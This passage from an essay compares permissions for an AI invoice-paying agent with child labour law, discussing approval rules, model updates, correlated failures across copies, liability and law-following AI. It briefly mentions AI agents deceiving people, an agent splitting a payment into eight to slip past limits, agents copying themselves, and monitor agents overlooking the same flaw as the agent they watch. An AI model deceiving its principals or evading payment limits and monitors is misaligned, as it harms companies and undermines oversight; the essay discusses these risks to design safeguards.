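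Until the auditor notices a careless approver, the fixed rules have to protect the company. Like the key to the baler, the ban on changing bank details works even if nobody is paying attention. The approver also comes from outside the purchasing department, because purchasing staff want their suppliers paid quickly and would have the same conflict of interest as a parent who needs the child's wage.

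A dishonest approver is harder to deal with. An approver colluding with a supplier can reject all ten planted invoices and still approve the supplier's false one. The schedule limits the loss to $50,000 a day, but detecting the fraud would require an ordinary audit.

The quality of approval may also decline over the longer term. IMDA points out that new staff usually learn a job through entry-level tasks, and that employees may lose basic operational knowledge if agents take those tasks over. A company that automates all its invoices could eventually have an approver who has never processed one. If trainees processed a few invoices a day by hand, the company would preserve some of that knowledge and still have someone who could pay the bills when the agent is suspended.

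### Whom the rules protect

Sivak and Schoettle compared driverless cars with teenage drivers, and Weber and Taneja named their design after an apprentice. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, discusses children alongside AI systems in connection with legal capacity. Comparing AI permissions with child labour law raises other difficulties.

The comparison with minors fails partly because child labour law mainly protects the child, whereas an agent's limits protect other people. For example, the 7 p.m. finishing time for 15-year-olds leaves time for homework and sleep, which an agent doesn't need.

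Some rules for young workers also protect the public. A 15-year-old lifeguard needs a certificate largely for the swimmers' safety, and the conditions on driving at 17 protect passengers and other road users as well as the driver. These rules are better models for agents than limits based on school hours.

A company can reasonably be stricter with an agent than the law is with a young person of similar ability. A capable 17-year-old who is wrongly barred from a job loses wages and experience. If a company wrongly bars its agent from a task, the company loses some staff time, but few people would think the agent had suffered an injustice. A teenager also has a strong personal reason to be careful around a meat slicer, while an agent that pays the wrong supplier loses no money of its own.

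### Growing up and being updated

Most people have better judgment at 17 than they had at 15, so a birthday is some evidence of fitness, though weak. A new version number is much weaker evidence, because an updated model may read invoices more accurately but be worse at detecting forged ones. A model may also improve more in a month than a teenager does in a year, so a fixed waiting period could be far too long or far too short.

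This is a serious objection to age bands for agents, but labour law also uses tests and certificates. Those work better for agents, provided a certificate expires when the agent's model changes.

Age limits are also easier to accept because each worker outgrows them. A careful 16-year-old who may not use a slicer has to wait two years, as everyone older did. A ban on an agent can last indefinitely, even after better models have made it pointless. The company can review its list of bans every six months and require a written reason to keep or lift each one, much as countries with the lower minimum age of 14 must keep justifying it to the ILO.

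Such a review should not loosen the rules automatically. For example, the ban on changing bank details should remain until the company can confirm a new account without relying on the agent.

### Thousands of copies of one worker

A teenage clerk who misreads an invoice makes one mistake at one company. If 1,000 companies each employ a different clerk, and each clerk has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on a given day, about ten companies will be affected each day.

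Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same agent, and some event triggers a flaw in it on one day in a hundred. The average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 agents fail on the same day and none fail on the other 99. If every agent spends its full $10,000 before anybody reacts, the total loss is $10 million. Each company's limits have worked as intended, and no company could have foreseen the loss from its own record.

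Copies of a faulty AI agent can all make the same mistake at once. Child labour violations can also have a common cause, as they did at PSSI, but the children at its 13 plants would not all have made the same mistake on the same night. A regulator or supplier therefore needs a way to stop every copy of a faulty agent, as California can restrict a whole fleet of self-driving cars.

Shared flaws also weaken some kinds of supervision. IMDA's suggested methods include using agents to monitor other agents. If the monitor runs on the same model as the invoice agent, it may overlook the same forged invoice. A fixed limit on payments to each supplier does not have this weakness.

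The law would also have to decide how to count copies of an agent. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) notes that an agent might soon copy itself and delegate tasks to the copies, and that courts may need rules on when several copies of a model count as one actor. The invoice schedule avoids the question by counting money instead of copies. That would be harder for an agent whose mistakes can't be measured in a common unit, such as one that gives advice.

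### Rights and complaints

A young worker has the right to complain to an inspector about unpaid wages or a dangerous machine, but an AI agent has no such right, and a company would be unwise to rely on it to report its own errors. A human agent has a legal duty to tell the person they act for any important facts. Kolt explains that this duty is hard to apply to AI because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a system "knows", and because AI agents can deceive people.

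Young workers often stay silent too, as several children at Grand Island did. A complete log of an agent's payments may be more useful than the testimony of a child who fears losing a job. But a log omits anything its designers didn't decide to record, such as a danger that a worker could mention without being asked.

Suppliers will make some of the complaints instead. A supplier will soon phone the company about an unpaid invoice but may not report a duplicate payment, so the auditor should look harder for overpayments than for missed payments.

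### Who is responsible when an agent goes wrong

In law, an agent acts for another person, called the principal, and can bind that person. A minor can be an agent. When a 16-year-old cashier sells a coat, the sale binds the shop, even though the cashier could cancel most contracts made on their own behalf. Fourie describes the general position that children are legal persons who can hold rights and duties but have less power than adults to create new ones by their own actions.

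An AI agent is in nearly the opposite position. It can order goods or pay a bill, but it is not a legal person. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that an AI system cannot be an agent under the common law. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of the American rules, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It qualifies this with "at present", and some scholars already disagree.

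Legal duties therefore fall on people and companies. The comparison with minors works well here, since American child labour law penalises the employer and not the child. Fining the invoice agent would make no sense, because it has no money and may not respond to penalties as a person would. Naming the finance director in the schedule gives somebody a reason to care about the limits, but it should not relieve the company of liability.

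Dividing responsibility between companies is harder. Kolt suggests considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. If the supplier replaced the model overnight without notice, the supplier was best placed to prevent a resulting loss. If the approver accepted everything for a year and nobody checked, the fault lies mainly with the company that used the agent.

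Ordinary agency law could encourage companies to supervise their AI agents less, because a principal's liability often depends on how much control it had. Kolt also discusses liability for negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent, which would discourage lax supervision. But that liability covers only foreseeable harm, and a company could argue that nobody expected its agent to split a payment into eight. American courts rejected a similar excuse from the amusement parks that found it hard to track their young employees' hours, and they should reject this one too, because split payments are a well-known risk.

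It seems fair to expect more of a product built to handle invoices than of a general assistant. But Kolt warns that holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care might lead large developers to avoid making them, leaving them to smaller firms that make less reliable ones.

### Legal duties for the agent itself

The schedule does not prevent a finance director from using the agent to break the law. Suppose the director tells the agent to pay an $800 bribe to an official through a supplier on the approved list. The payment is below every limit and needs no approval.

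*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article that O'Keefe co-wrote, proposes that developers design agents to refuse such orders. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for the person they serve. The article focuses mainly on government, where a loyal but lawless agent could carry out orders that a human official might refuse, and where legal immunity can make it hard to hold anyone to account. Under its proposal, anyone who wanted to use an agent in a high-stakes setting would first have to show that it follows the law. The article leaves open whether to extend this requirement to other settings, including the handling of most companies' invoices.

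The law imposes duties on persons, which is a legal obstacle for AI agents. O'Keefe compares telling AI systems to follow the law with saying that "cows should follow the law". The article proposes to solve this by making AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have any rights. A child, by contrast, has rights from birth and takes on fuller legal responsibility with age.

A simpler solution would be to call an agent's action illegal whenever the same action by a human would be. O'Keefe objects that this rule is difficult to apply when an agent does something no human could, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once or erasing part of its own memory. The rule would also not work for laws written only for AI. These objections are reasonable, but they matter little for the bribe, which would plainly be illegal if a clerk paid it. A company could also instruct its agent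 not to pay bribes without changing the agent's legal status.

*A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that a small group of drafters cannot design a new legal scheme for agents in advance, because they cannot foresee the complications of such a general technology. It would instead treat agents as tools, hold users responsible for what their agents do, and let judges adapt agency law case by case. A user could escape responsibility if the agent went far outside the scope of its "employment", which the essay defines by the user agreement and the instructions the agent received.

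This approach would let judges develop the law through real disputes, and the long neglect of the hazardous occupations orders shows how outdated a fixed list can become. But judges usually act only after somebody has suffered a loss, and one faulty model can cause thousands of losses before the first case reaches court. Rules made in advance are more useful where the danger is already clear, as it is with an agent that can redirect payments.

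A written schedule would help a court decide what the agent had permission to do, but it should not be enough to excuse the company. If the schedule bans changes to bank details but the company's software allows the agent to make them, the company should be responsible for any money lost as a result.
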